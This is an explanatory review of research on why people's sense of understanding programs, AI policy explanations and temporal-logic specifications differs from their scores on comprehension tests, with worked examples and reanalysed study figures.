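# Why people's sense of understanding a program can differ from their performance on comprehension tests

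## What are perceived and comprehension-tested interpretability?

Perceived interpretability is how understandable people say a program is, or how well they say they understand it. Comprehension-tested interpretability is how well they perform on questions or tasks that require understanding the program. The two measures do not always agree. A program here is any explicit set of instructions or rules that determines what a system does, written in a notation people can read, such as Java code, a few if-else rules, a decision tree, or a logical specification. Software engineers use both measures to compare ways of writing code. Researchers in explainable AI, who try to make the behaviour of AI systems intelligible to people, use both to compare explanations, because one way to explain a system is to write out what it does as a short program.

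Take an invented program for a car on a motorway with two lanes in its direction, where traffic keeps to the right:

```
if another car is near ahead:
    if there is a free lane to the left:
        move left
    else:
        slow down
else:
    keep lane and speed
```

The program expresses a policy, which is a rule for choosing an agent's action in each situation. Suppose a reader studies the program for half a minute and calls it clear. A researcher then asks what the car will do after it has moved left and passed a slower car, with open road ahead. The reader answers that it will return to the right lane, as human drivers do. But no line of the program moves the car right, so it will stay in the left lane permanently.

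### What researchers ask

The reader answered "clear" to one particular question. Researchers ask people at least four kinds of questions about programs, and an answer to one kind can't substitute for an answer to another.

Claimed understanding is what people report when asked directly whether they understood a program. In *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues gave 63 developers and students Java methods to read, with buttons for "I understood the method" and "I cannot understand the method". Other researchers ask people to rate the program instead of their own understanding. This is slightly different, because a programmer can find a method badly written and still understand it. In *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments*, Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner (2022) reviewed 95 experiments published between 1979 and 2019. Participants rated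 how comprehensible the code was in ten of them, and rated their own understanding in only two.

A confidence rating applies to a single answer. The reader of the driving program might claim to understand it but be only 60% sure that the car returns to the right lane. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen, 2025) lists confidence ratings among four methods of evaluating code comprehension, alongside tasks such as describing what the code does. Using confidence ratings this way is common, but they only record what readers report about their comprehension and don't test it.

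Usability ratings are even further from a test of comprehension. In *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023) showed people the policy of a simulated car and then had them rate sixteen statements, such as "This explainable agent would be easy to use" and "Using this explainable agent is a wise idea". They had adapted the list from a survey about online services. None of the statements is about whether the person understands how the car decides, and the closest is about whether it would be "easy to get the information I need".

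Preference is a choice between alternatives. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes one version, binary forced choice, in which people see two explanations and pick the one they think is better. This only ranks the explanations, and someone can prefer one of two programs while understanding neither.

The word "readable" blurs these distinctions further. Scalabrino and colleagues give the example of four lines of code that fetch the cookies for a web address and attach them to a request. Most developers would call this code readable because the lines are short and the names are meaningful. But a developer who does not know the library cannot tell whether the call that fetches the cookies might return nothing or raise an error. Some "readability" research measures perceived interpretability. Feitelson (2021), in *Considerations and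 Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension*, points to a much-cited readability study whose participants judged "how easy a block of code is to understand".

### What researchers test

Feitelson describes a comprehension experiment as a challenge in which a person who claims to understand some code has to prove it by doing something with it. Therefore, "the task defines what 'comprehension' means". *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) also treats comprehension as relative to what a developer is trying to do. The table below shows how a researcher would apply the main kinds of test to the driving program. The last column gives the number of experiments that used each kind, as counted by Wyrich and colleagues.

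| Test | Example | Experiments (of 95) |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | The car has just overtaken and the road ahead is open. What does it do? | 26 |
| State the purpose | Summarise in a sentence what the program does. | 22 |
| Say what a change would do | Suppose "near" meant 100 metres instead of 30. How would the driving differ? | no separate count |
| Find a fault | Someone has changed "free lane" to "occupied lane". Find the error. | 7 |
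| Extend the program | Add a rule that brings the car back to the right lane. | 3 |
| Recall it | Write the program out from memory. | 7 |

Wyrich and colleagues also counted 33 experiments with "comprehension questions", a loose category that can include several of these. The counts overlap because some experiments used more than one kind of test.

Comprehension tests differ in how much understanding they require. People can predict a program's output with the code in front of them by working through it line by line. Feitelson classes this as interpretation, which requires understanding each instruction but not the whole program. If the experimenter removes the program before asking, the same question requires a mental picture of the whole, which Feitelson counts as comprehension. The reader of the driving program failed to predict its output even with the program in view. Yet the same reader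 would probably pass a test of purpose, because "it overtakes slow cars when it can and brakes when it can't" is a fair summary that doesn't reveal the false belief about what happens afterwards. So two comprehension tests can give different results for the same person, even without comparing either result to the person's own rating of their understanding.

Fault-finding tasks also differ in what they require. Oertel and colleagues planted small errors in working code, such as a number off by one or a negated condition, and asked participants to find them and to rate their own comprehension. Errors like these are visible in the code. Feitelson distinguishes them from errors of omission, which people can notice only if they already have some idea of what the code should do. The missing return to the right lane may not be a fault, but if it is, it is an error of omission.

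Recall is the test furthest from ordinary programming work. Shneiderman (1977), in *Measuring computer program quality and comprehension*, considered recall alongside debugging, modifying and simulating a program by hand. Feitelson recounts an early experiment in which Shneiderman found that people who recalled a program better were also better at modifying it.

Most experimenters score these tasks by correctness (70 of the 95), and many also record time. The two measures can give different results. In a loop experiment Feitelson describes, people were slower with loops that counted down, but made more mistakes with loops that started or stopped at an unusual place. The experimenters took time as a sign of difficulty and errors as a sign of surprise. On that reading, people would answer questions about the driving program quickly but incorrectly.

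A minority of experiments collect both participants' opinions and their comprehension scores. Of the 95 experiments Wyrich and colleagues reviewed, 27 collected personal opinions, and about 15 of those (55.6%) also measured correctness.

### Simulatability

Machine-learning researchers call the prediction test simulatability. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, proposed that a model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in "reasonable" time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. Lipton used this criterion to argue against the habit of calling whole families of models interpretable. A long enough rule list or a deep enough decision tree fails it, and may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Lipton also noted that a tree's size can mean either its total number of nodes or the length of the path a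 given input follows.

Lipton's condition concerns what a person could do. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses simulatability in this sense, and ensures it for its decision trees by limiting their depth. The driving program easily meets the condition, since anyone can step through it in seconds, but the reader still made a wrong prediction. A program can therefore be simulatable in this sense even when people fail to simulate it.

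Doshi-Velez and Kim turned the idea from a property of the model into two tasks for people. In forward simulation, people see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would need to change to produce a different one. Later papers test counterfactual simulatability differently. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) shows people an altered input and asks them to predict the model's output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) runs this test twice, first without an explanation and then with one, to measure how much the explanation improves predictions.

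*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) observes that there is no standard way to measure interpretability. Its survey used the share of multiple-choice questions about a formula's output that people answered correctly, while an earlier study measured how far people's estimates were from the true output. Here, simulatability means how accurately a person can predict a program's output or next action on a given input.

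### Claims against results

A yes-or-no claim and a test with a pass mark combine into four cases:

| | Passes the test | Fails the test |
|---|---|---|
| Says "I understand it" | Correct claim | Overclaiming |
| Says "I do not understand it" | Underclaiming | Correct disclaimer |

The driving reader overclaimed, meaning that they said they understood the program and then failed the test. The term doesn't imply dishonesty. Underclaiming also covers people who rate a program as hard and then pass. Scalabrino and colleagues call the overclaiming cell "Binary Deceptiveness", which implies that the code misled its reader. The count is the same under either name, and the label isn't evidence of whether the reader or the program was at fault.

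The number of people in each cell depends on the design of the experiment. Scalabrino and colleagues asked three verification questions per method, so a participant could score 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Raising the pass mark from 50% to 70% would therefore reclassify everyone who claimed understanding and got two answers right as an overclaimer. Only participants who pressed "I understood the method" received the questions, so the experiment could detect overclaiming but not underclaiming.

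### Calibration and discrimination

One claim about a whole program is a coarse measure. If people instead state their confidence in each of several answers, a researcher can compute two finer quantities, which come from the study of metacognition, people's judgement of their own thinking. *Differences in metacognitive functioning between obsessive–compulsive disorder patients and highly compulsive individuals* defines both as simple differences:

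- calibration is average confidence minus the share of answers that are right, so that zero is a perfect match and a positive figure means overconfidence;
- discrimination is average confidence when right minus average confidence when wrong.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each answer ten prediction questions about the driving program. All three correctly answer the six questions about a slow car ahead. In the other four, about what happens after overtaking, all three wrongly predict that the car returns to the right lane.

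| | Confidence on the 6 right answers | Confidence on the 4 wrong answers | Average confidence | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 90% | 50% | 74% | +14 | +40 |
| Cleo | 50% | 75% | 60% | 0 | −25 |

All three score 60%. Ana and Cleo are perfectly calibrated, but Ana's confidence is no help in choosing which answers to recheck, and going by Cleo's would mean rechecking the correct ones. Ben is overconfident, but rechecking the answers Ben was least confident about would reveal every mistake. *Calibration Research* describes a student much like Cleo, who expects to score 85% on a test and does, but is most confident about the items they got wrong.

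Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warn that researchers often conflate the two quantities. They add that the same person tends to show better discrimination on an easy task than on a hard one. If readers of a decision tree discriminate better than readers of a text, the tree may just have made the questions easier. Fleming and Lau recommend a measure, meta-*d*′, that corrects for this by comparing people's confidence ratings with the best possible ratings at the same level of performance. But it needs many answers per person, and according to *Differences in metacognitive functioning*, even 36 per condition are too few. Tambwekar and Gombolay asked only four prediction questions, once without an explanation and once with one. With so few, even the simple difference can be impossible to calculate, because a person who gets everything right has no wrong answers to compare.

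Measuring calibration requires confidence and accuracy to be on the same scale. Tambwekar and Gombolay offered five verbal confidence options and coded "very confident" as 0.8, but a person who chose that option may not have expected to be right 80% of the time. This is less of a problem for measuring discrimination, which only requires people to use the scale consistently.

*Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval* reports that, for ordinary prose, correlations between readers' judgements of their comprehension and their later performance typically average about 0.25 to 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking and 0 is none. The correlation may be different for programs, because a reader can in principle check a prediction line by line.

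### Three meanings of "the measures diverge"

Researchers use this phrase for three different findings. The first is that a person misjudges how well they understand a program, as the driving reader did. The second is that people in a group who rate their understanding higher do not score higher on comprehension tests. The third is that the format people rate best does not produce the best scores, which Tambwekar and Gombolay found when they compared text with decision trees.

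None of these implies the others. If everyone overestimates their score by two marks, every individual is wrong, but ratings still rank both people and formats correctly. Ratings can also rank people correctly within each format but rank the formats wrongly. Suppose three people read a policy as text, rate its clarity 5, 6 and 7 out of 7, and score 4, 5 and 6 out of 10 on a comprehension test. Three others read the same policy as a tree, rate it 3, 4 and 5, and score 6, 7 and 8. Within each format, people who give higher ratings get higher scores, but text has a higher average rating than the tree (6 versus 4) and a lower average score (5 versus 7). An analyst who pooled all six people would find a correlation of −0.2 between ratings and scores, and might wrongly conclude that people have no idea how well they understand.

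The two findings also require different evidence. A researcher can show that ratings misrank people or formats by comparing two orderings, one by rating and one by test score. To show that a particular person is wrong about a particular program, the researcher needs a claim and a test that refer to the same thing. A clarity rating of 6 out of 7 is not such a claim, because the researcher can't tell from it how many of ten predictions the person expects to get right.

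## Do people predict a program best from the format they rate highest?

People don't always predict a program best from the format they rate highest. The main evidence is an experiment with a simulated self-driving car. People who read the car's policy as simplified text rated it more useful than people who read it as a decision tree, but the people with the tree predicted the car's actions better. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024), the journal version of a 2023 preprint, describes this as a tradeoff between preference and performance. The finding is weaker than that description suggests, mostly because of who the participants were and which questions they answered on the questionnaire.

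### One policy in four formats

The policy came from a collection of 200 driving policies that online workers had written for an earlier project, described in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2022). Each worker built a decision tree by choosing from a fixed list of questions and actions. Tambwekar and Gombolay picked a policy of the largest size in the collection, a full tree with seven yes-or-no questions and eight endpoints, in which every path to an action passes through three of the questions.

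They recruited 231 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and gave each person one of four versions of the policy:

- the tree, drawn as a diagram;
- basic text, a paragraph generated from the tree with sentence templates;
- simplified text, which the researchers had reworded and indented to make it easier to follow;
- a program, written as if-else statements.

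All four contain the same information, so a reader of any version could in principle make the same predictions.

Participants first watched a one-minute video of the car on a three-lane highway. Some saw it reach a finish line and others saw it crash, although the same policy drove the car in both videos. They then watched four eight-second clips and, for each, chose what the car would do next from five options, such as "move right and speed up" or "maintain speed and crash into the car ahead". They also rated their confidence in each answer. Random guessing would produce an average of 0.8 correct answers out of four. Participants then received their version of the policy and repeated the prediction tasks. They finished with the sixteen-statement questionnaire on usability and trust.

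### Predictions and ratings

The table gives Tambwekar and Gombolay's estimates of the differences between formats. The standard error measures how uncertain each estimate is, and an estimate more than about twice its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

| Measure | Comparison | Estimated difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions (of 4) | Tree above simplified text | 1.26 | 0.37 |
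| Correct predictions (of 4) | Tree above basic text | 1.14 | 0.35 |
| Correct predictions, weighted by confidence | Tree above simplified text | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Correct predictions, weighted by confidence | Tree above basic text | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Confidence-weighted gain score | Tree above simplified text | 2.52 | 0.56 |
| Confidence-weighted gain score | Program above simplified text | 1.41 | 0.56 |
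| Perceived usefulness | Simplified text above tree | 29.1 | 12.5 |
| Perceived usefulness | Simplified text above program | 47.6 | 12.5 |

An advantage of more than one correct answer out of four is large. The size of the usefulness differences is harder to judge because Tambwekar and Gombolay transformed those ratings mathematically before analysing them. The figure of 29.1 is therefore not in questionnaire points.

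Participants rated the program harder to use than any of the other three formats. The paper reports no significant difference in ease of use between the tree and either text format. Participants given the program were less inclined to use the agent in future than those given simplified text. Trust did not differ significantly between formats.

The reversal between text and tree depends on one of the five rating scales, perceived usefulness, and on one of the two texts. The paper's abstract states more broadly that participants found "language-based" explanations significantly more usable. That fairly describes how text compared with the program, but for text compared with the tree, the claim is based on an estimate 2.3 times its standard error.

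### How the gain score works

The gain score combines accuracy and confidence. Each answer counts as +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, multiplied by the person's confidence, which runs from 0.2 ("not confident") to 1.0 ("extremely confident") in steps of 0.2. The score is the total after the explanation minus the total before it:

```
score = sum of (confidence × result) after
      − sum of (confidence × result) before
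```

Tambwekar and Gombolay's preprint mixed up "before" and "after" when it defined the results, and the journal version corrects this.

Suppose a participant gets two answers right and two wrong in the first round, all at confidence 0.6. The total is 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. After reading the tree, the participant gets three right at 0.8 and one wrong at 0.4, for a total of 2.4 − 0.4 = 2.0. The score is 2.0 − 0 = 2.0. It reflects one more correct answer, higher confidence in the correct answers, and lower confidence in the wrong one.

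But the score can also rise when someone learns nothing. Take a participant who gets three right and one wrong in both rounds, with confidence 0.4 throughout the first round and 1.0 throughout the second:

| | Three right answers | One wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, at confidence 0.4 | +1.2 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| After, at confidence 1.0 | +3.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 |

This participant gains 1.2 points without changing any answers. They also haven't become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because their confidence is the same for both within each round. The score can also fall when someone learns. A participant who moves from three right answers and one wrong at confidence 1.0 to four right at confidence 0.4 drops from 2.0 to 1.6.

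This happens because the formula gives more confident answers a higher average score whenever a person is more likely to be right than wrong. If someone has a 60% chance of being right, an answer at confidence 0.6 earns 0.12 points on average (0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.6), while the same answer at confidence 1.0 earns 0.2. Participants had no obvious reason to exploit this, but an explanation that only makes people feel surer will still raise the scores of those who were already mostly right.

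This doesn't undermine the result for trees, because people who read them also made more correct predictions. It matters more for programs, because the paper reports that they beat simplified text on the gain score but doesn't report that they led to more correct predictions. Some of their advantage may therefore have been a change in confidence.

### Programming experience

Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any computer science experience. Tambwekar and Gombolay report that people with little experience had "improved relative prediction scores" with simplified text, by 2.16 points compared with the tree and 1.44 compared with the program. In the 2022 paper on the same 231 people, Tambwekar and colleagues give similar figures for the number of correct predictions. People with little experience improved by 1.01 with simplified text and 1.04 with basic text, compared with the tree.

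It is easy to read this as saying that inexperienced people predicted better from text than from the tree. More likely, it means that the tree helped them less than it helped experienced people. Figures like these usually come from an interaction term in a regression, which gives the amount to add to the main estimate for one group. The main estimate then describes the other group and not the average participant. If that is how the researchers set up their analysis, the advantages for inexperienced people are as follows:

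| Comparison | Main estimate | Adjustment for little experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree above simplified text, correct predictions | 1.26 | −1.01 | 0.25 |
| Tree above basic text, correct predictions | 1.14 | −1.04 | 0.09 |
| Tree above simplified text, gain score | 2.52 | −2.16 | 0.36 |
| Program above simplified text, gain score | 1.41 | −1.44 | −0.02 |

On this reading, the format hardly affected the predictions of inexperienced people, who were about four-fifths of the sample. The large advantage for trees would come from the 46 experienced people, about a dozen per format.

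This is an inference, because neither paper includes the full regression, but the standard errors support it. With 231 people split equally among four formats, a standard error of 0.37 on a four-question test would be possible only if nearly everyone had scored either zero or four. A standard error of that size is about what one would expect with 46 people.

People with more experience also rated the two texts less far above the program for usefulness, ease of use and general attitude. Because they also gained more from programs than inexperienced people did, their ratings of programs were closer to their performance with them. Part of the overall mismatch may therefore come from averaging experienced and inexperienced people together. However, the measure of experience was crude. Participants rated their own experience on a four-point scale, which Tambwekar and Gombolay suggest replacing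 with a short competency quiz.

### What the participants were rating

Each participant in this experiment saw only one format, so nobody chose text over a tree. The result that the paper calls a preference is a difference between two groups' average ratings. A person who had seen both formats might have ranked them differently.

Participants weren't rating their own understanding either. The three usefulness statements were about whether using "this explainable agent" would be useful and would improve the person's effectiveness and performance, so participants were judging the car and its explanation together. Someone who worked out from the tree that the car was about to hit the vehicle ahead would have understood it well, but would have had good reason to give it a low rating for usefulness.

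The car's driving in the introductory videos influenced participants' ratings. Those who saw the car finish safely had a better attitude towards the agent than those who saw it crash, even though the policy was the same. The choice of video had no detectable effect on their gain scores.

An informative explanation can be unwelcome, because it should make people doubt a first choice that was wrong. One participant complained that the program made them "second guess" their first choice, and added that it was not "reassuring and confirming". Another ignored the text and relied on the video, saying they were "better with visual learning". Across the whole sample, though, people's descriptions of themselves as visual or verbal learners did not predict their ratings or their performance.

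### When the same people use every format

In a later experiment from the same research group, *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025), 30 people compared formats directly while directing a car through a simulated city with roadblocks. At each junction, an assistant suggested a direction and explained it with a sentence, an image with the relevant regions highlighted, or a decision tree with the relevant path highlighted. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and the explanations for these contained a giveaway that participants had learned to look for, such as a reference to the weather. Participants therefore had to detect bad advice rather than predict what a policy would do.

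Participants ranked sentences first, images second and trees last, but they did not perform best with sentences on every measure. They accepted bad advice less often with sentences than with images, and Silva and colleagues report no significant difference between sentences and trees on this measure. Trees took longest to read but led to fewer mistakes in a row than either alternative. The researchers interpret this as a sign that trees helped people see why their last decision had been wrong.

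Silva and colleagues also grouped participants by their favourite format, and found no significant evidence that people performed best with their favourite. But the study had only 30 participants, divided into groups, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

In their second experiment, with 60 people, software chose the formats. One version used only participants' feedback, given after each junction, on whether they wanted to see that format again. Another version also used their past mistakes, and gave more weight to performance when it predicted an error. Participants accepted more bad advice and took longer routes with the version that followed only their preferences. They also gave that version more positive feedback during the task, but in written comments afterwards they appeared to judge it worse at accommodating their preferences. The format people rate highest can therefore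 depend on whether researchers ask during the task or after it.

People sometimes perform best with the format they rate highest. *Comprehension vs. Adoption* (Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments by Kosar and colleagues on domain-specific languages, which are small programming languages designed for one kind of task. Participants answered more comprehension questions correctly with domain-specific languages than with general-purpose ones, and also rated the domain-specific languages as simpler.

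Testing whether prediction scores and ratings rank formats alike requires at least two formats. *ReShap* (2026) asked 50 people to predict the moves of a decision tree playing Ms. Pac-Man and to rate their trust in it. But it showed everyone the same tree and no other format, so its results can't be used to compare formats on either measure.

### Do people who understand a tool better rate it higher?

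Even if ratings rank formats wrongly, they could still predict which people understand a given format best. Broccia and colleagues tested this for Neverlang, a tool for building programming languages from reusable parts, in three experiments with a total of 50 students who had never used Neverlang. After some training, the students answered questions about which statements were valid and what pieces of code meant. In the third experiment, they also modified code.

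The students then rated Neverlang's ease of use, its usefulness and their intention to use it. One ease-of-use statement was "It was easy for me to understand what the code in Neverlang meant", so the ease rating is closer to perceived interpretability than the ratings of the self-driving car were.

About 76% of students scored above 60%, the pass mark in Italian universities, but only 48% rated ease of use positively. The table shows the correlations between students' total test scores and their ratings. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the three experiments combined, which is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

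| Rating | First experiment (21 people) | Second (8) | Third (21) | Combined range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of use | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.09 | −0.14 to 0.44 |
| Usefulness | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.14 | −0.20 to 0.39 |
| Intention to use | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.16 | −0.19 to 0.40 |

Broccia and colleagues conclude that there is no discernible relationship between comprehension and acceptance. Their data make a strong relationship unlikely but are compatible with a weak one, such as the correlation of about 0.25 that is typical when people judge their comprehension of ordinary prose. The correlation between ease-of-use ratings and scores on the questions about what code meant was close to that in all three experiments (0.21, 0.25 and 0.24). A study would need about 120 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small, and this one had 50.

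The ratings correlated much more strongly with one another. Intention to use had a correlation of 0.55 with ease of use and 0.52 with usefulness. Questionnaires like this may therefore be a reasonable guide to whether people say they would adopt a tool, but not to whether they can read its code.

More training didn't noticeably change how easy people found the tool either. The eight doctoral students in the second experiment attended a 12-hour seminar, while the other two groups watched a video of about 15 minutes. The seminar group had a somewhat higher average test score (78%, against 72% and 69%), but its average ease rating was 3.1 out of 5, compared with 3.0 and 3.2 in the others.

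Broccia and colleagues suggest two explanations for the weak relationship. Some students may have scored high because they were good programmers or paid close attention, rather than because they found Neverlang easy. Students who understood it better may also have noticed more of its faults and rated it lower as a result. The experiments tested neither explanation, and the researchers propose interviewing the more proficient users about what they see as the tool's strengths and weaknesses.

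## Do people know when they have misread a formal rule?

People often don't know when they have misread a formal rule. A formal rule, or specification, states in precise notation what a system must and must not do. In the most direct test, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people to judge whether such rules would make a simulated robot win a game. Participants got 45% of the answers right, and were almost as confident when wrong as when right. The test was demanding, though. People misread formal rules less often when the questions are simpler.

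### How to read a temporal logic rule

Temporal logic adds a few operators for time to the "and", "or" and "not" of ordinary logic. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a sequence of moments. Signal temporal logic (STL) also handles measured quantities, such as position and speed, and gives each temporal operator a time window.

| Rule | Symbols | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| always[0,20] A | G[0,20] A | A holds at every step from 0 to 20 |
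| eventually[0,20] A | F[0,20] A | A holds at one or more steps from 0 to 20 |
| A until[0,20] B | A U[0,20] B | B holds at some step from 0 to 20, and A holds at every step before that |

The logical "until" differs most from its everyday meaning. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, give the example of a robot whose motor is on until it reaches its destination. An English speaker will probably assume that the motor then switches off, but the logical "until" lets it keep running.

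A rule can also permit behaviour that its reader never considered. Take an invented game in which a robot starts at home and has 20 steps to fetch a flag and bring it back, without ever standing next to a guard. Someone writes this specification:

```
always[0,20] (not next to guard)
and eventually[0,20] (at flag)
and eventually[0,20] (at home)
```

In words, the robot is never next to the guard, is at the flag at some point, and is at home at some point. This sounds like a description of a winning trip. But the robot is already at home at step 0, so the third line is true before it moves. A robot that walks to the flag and stays there satisfies the whole specification and loses the game. The writer can fix this by putting one "eventually" inside the other:

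```
always[0,20] (not next to guard)
and eventually[0,10] (at flag and eventually[0,10] (at home))
```

The inner window now starts when the robot is at the flag, so the robot has to come home after that, by step 20. A reader who approved the first version would have made the same kind of mistake as the reader who assumed the car in the driving program would return to the right lane because a sensible driver would.

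### Confidence in right and wrong answers

Siu and colleagues used a similar game of capture the flag on a grid, in which the opposing robots never moved. Each participant judged 30 pairs of a starting map and a specification, choosing from three answers:

- valid, because every plan that satisfies the specification wins;
- invalid, because no plan can satisfy it;
- invalid, because some plan that satisfies it loses.

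Participants also rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale. They saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English text, and some as decision trees. Beforehand, they answered practice questions with feedback, and the researchers paid them extra for each correct answer.

The typical participant scored 45%, better than the 33% expected from random guessing. But half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50% on average.

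The format had no significant effect on accuracy. The text version replaced every symbol with English, so unfamiliar symbols can't fully explain the errors. Participants still tended to prefer the text when they rated the three formats afterwards, although the differences were small. In Tambwekar and Gombolay's experiment, people also rated text above a decision tree, but the tree improved their predictions of what a car would do. The results may differ because readers can find the car's next action by following a single path through the tree, but must consider every path to judge whether a specification is valid.

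Participants were slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.005) but tiny, at 0.09 standard deviations, so their confidence would have been little help in choosing which answers to recheck. Siu and colleagues also call the participants overconfident, but that is harder to establish with a verbal confidence scale.

People more familiar with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems, tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.28. The 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar were very confident whether they were right or wrong, with no significant difference between the two, though 13 people are too few to rule out a moderate one. The task was also new to them, and Siu and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often use specifications for other purposes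 and may have little practice in checking them by hand. The result gives reason to doubt that knowing the notation is enough for people to notice their errors, but it doesn't show that experts are equally unaware of errors in their usual work.

### Affirmation bias

Participants usually judged valid specifications correctly (d = 0.82, a large effect) but usually misjudged specifications that allowed the robot to lose (d = −1.12). Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias. It is a serious problem for people checking a robot's rules, because they most need to catch the specifications that allow failure.

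They suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. A reader of the first flag specification might imagine the robot going to the flag and back, check this trip against each line, and find that it satisfies all three. That reader would answer "valid" without considering a robot that stays at the flag. A specification is invalid if even one plan loses, so finding a winning plan doesn't prove it valid. This strategy could also explain why confidence was so similar for right and wrong answers, since the reader finds a winning plan in both cases.

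The experiment recorded people's answers but not how they reached them, so other explanations are possible. Participants may have preferred to say "valid" when unsure. Siu and colleagues also cite older research in which people took longer to process negative than positive information.

A reanalysis of data from *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) showed a similar imbalance. In that study, people trained in linear temporal logic (LTL) judged whether a sequence of states satisfied a formula. They were right significantly more often than wrong in every case except one, which involved sequences that did not satisfy the formula.

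People overlook cases in other notations too. In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, Prasad, Austen and colleagues tested 50 people with programming experience on regular expressions, patterns that define which strings of text are acceptable. Participants had to choose, from four candidates, the pattern for words made of the letters a and b, at least two letters long, with a b in every even position. Only 11 chose correctly. Another 19 chose a pattern that accepts only words of even length, and so wrongly rejects "aba".

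Participants could also answer that they were unsure, but only five did. The other 34 gave a wrong answer. Some of these 34 may have had doubts, because a person who is 60% sure might still prefer to answer. But most people who misread the patterns did not say they were unsure, so their answers would not have warned someone relying on their judgement.

### Asking readers to show their work

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, followed up the capture-the-flag experiment by trying to improve people's judgements with active learning, in which students do exercises and think about what they are doing. They recruited 55 people for a similar game, in which a robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without getting too close to its opponents. Each participant judged whether each of ten specifications was valid, so random guessing would be right about half the time. The specifications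 used words such as "always" and "eventually" instead of symbols, but were longer than those in the first experiment.

A control group only gave answers. Two other groups first had to draw routes on the map that satisfied the specification. They drew three winning routes to answer "valid" or one losing route to answer "invalid". For one of these two groups, software checked each route and rejected any that broke the specification.

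| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Routes without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Routes with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent, but the differences in accuracy were not significant. After Hurley and colleagues excluded participants who had given up, each group had only about 15 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. It also lasted only one session, while many of the studies that found benefits from active learning followed students for a semester or more.

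The exercise didn't clearly help people recognise their errors either. Confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers in any of the three groups. The group that drew routes without feedback came closest (p = 0.040), but Hurley and colleagues used a stricter threshold of 0.016 because they were making three comparisons. People with more experience in science and engineering were more confident, and the correlation was stronger for wrong answers (0.53) than for right ones (0.32). Hurley and colleagues suggest that better performance justified this confidence, but in their main analysis they found no significant effect of such experience on accuracy.

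The design of the exercise may partly explain why it didn't help more. People had to produce three winning routes before answering "valid", which is what someone looking only for winning plans would do anyway. When a specification was invalid, people who answered incorrectly were more likely than those who answered correctly to have drawn routes that satisfied it. They could follow the constraints, but had not found a route that satisfied them but still lost.

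One participant searched in the more useful direction by imagining a "suicidal" robot that was trying to get caught. If the robot couldn't get caught, the participant checked whether it could still run out of time. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, or having software find and display them.

Unlike in the first experiment, accuracy in this one did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications. The affirmation bias may therefore depend on details of the task, such as the number of answer choices.

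### Easier questions about formal rules

The capture-the-flag task requires people to reason about every plan that a specification allows. Greenman and colleagues asked narrower questions about LTL. When students translated short formulas into English, 23% of their answers in one survey were wrong, compared with 15% for researchers who had used LTL before. Writing a formula from an English sentence was harder, with error rates of 47% for students and 28% for researchers.

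In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later gave similar questions to other groups. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers. Different groups received different questions, so comparisons between tasks are more reliable than those between groups.

| Group | Judge whether one sequence satisfies a formula | Describe a formula in English | Write a formula |
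|---|---|---|---|
| Students before any lecture on LTL | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| Students after lectures (2023 class) | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| Researchers, mostly from a specialist symposium | 8% | 20% | 34% |

All three groups made the fewest errors when judging a single sequence. Siu and colleagues cite a similar pattern in an experiment by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, where students learning the specification language Z were right 89% of the time about the meaning of symbols but only 63% of the time about incomplete operations.

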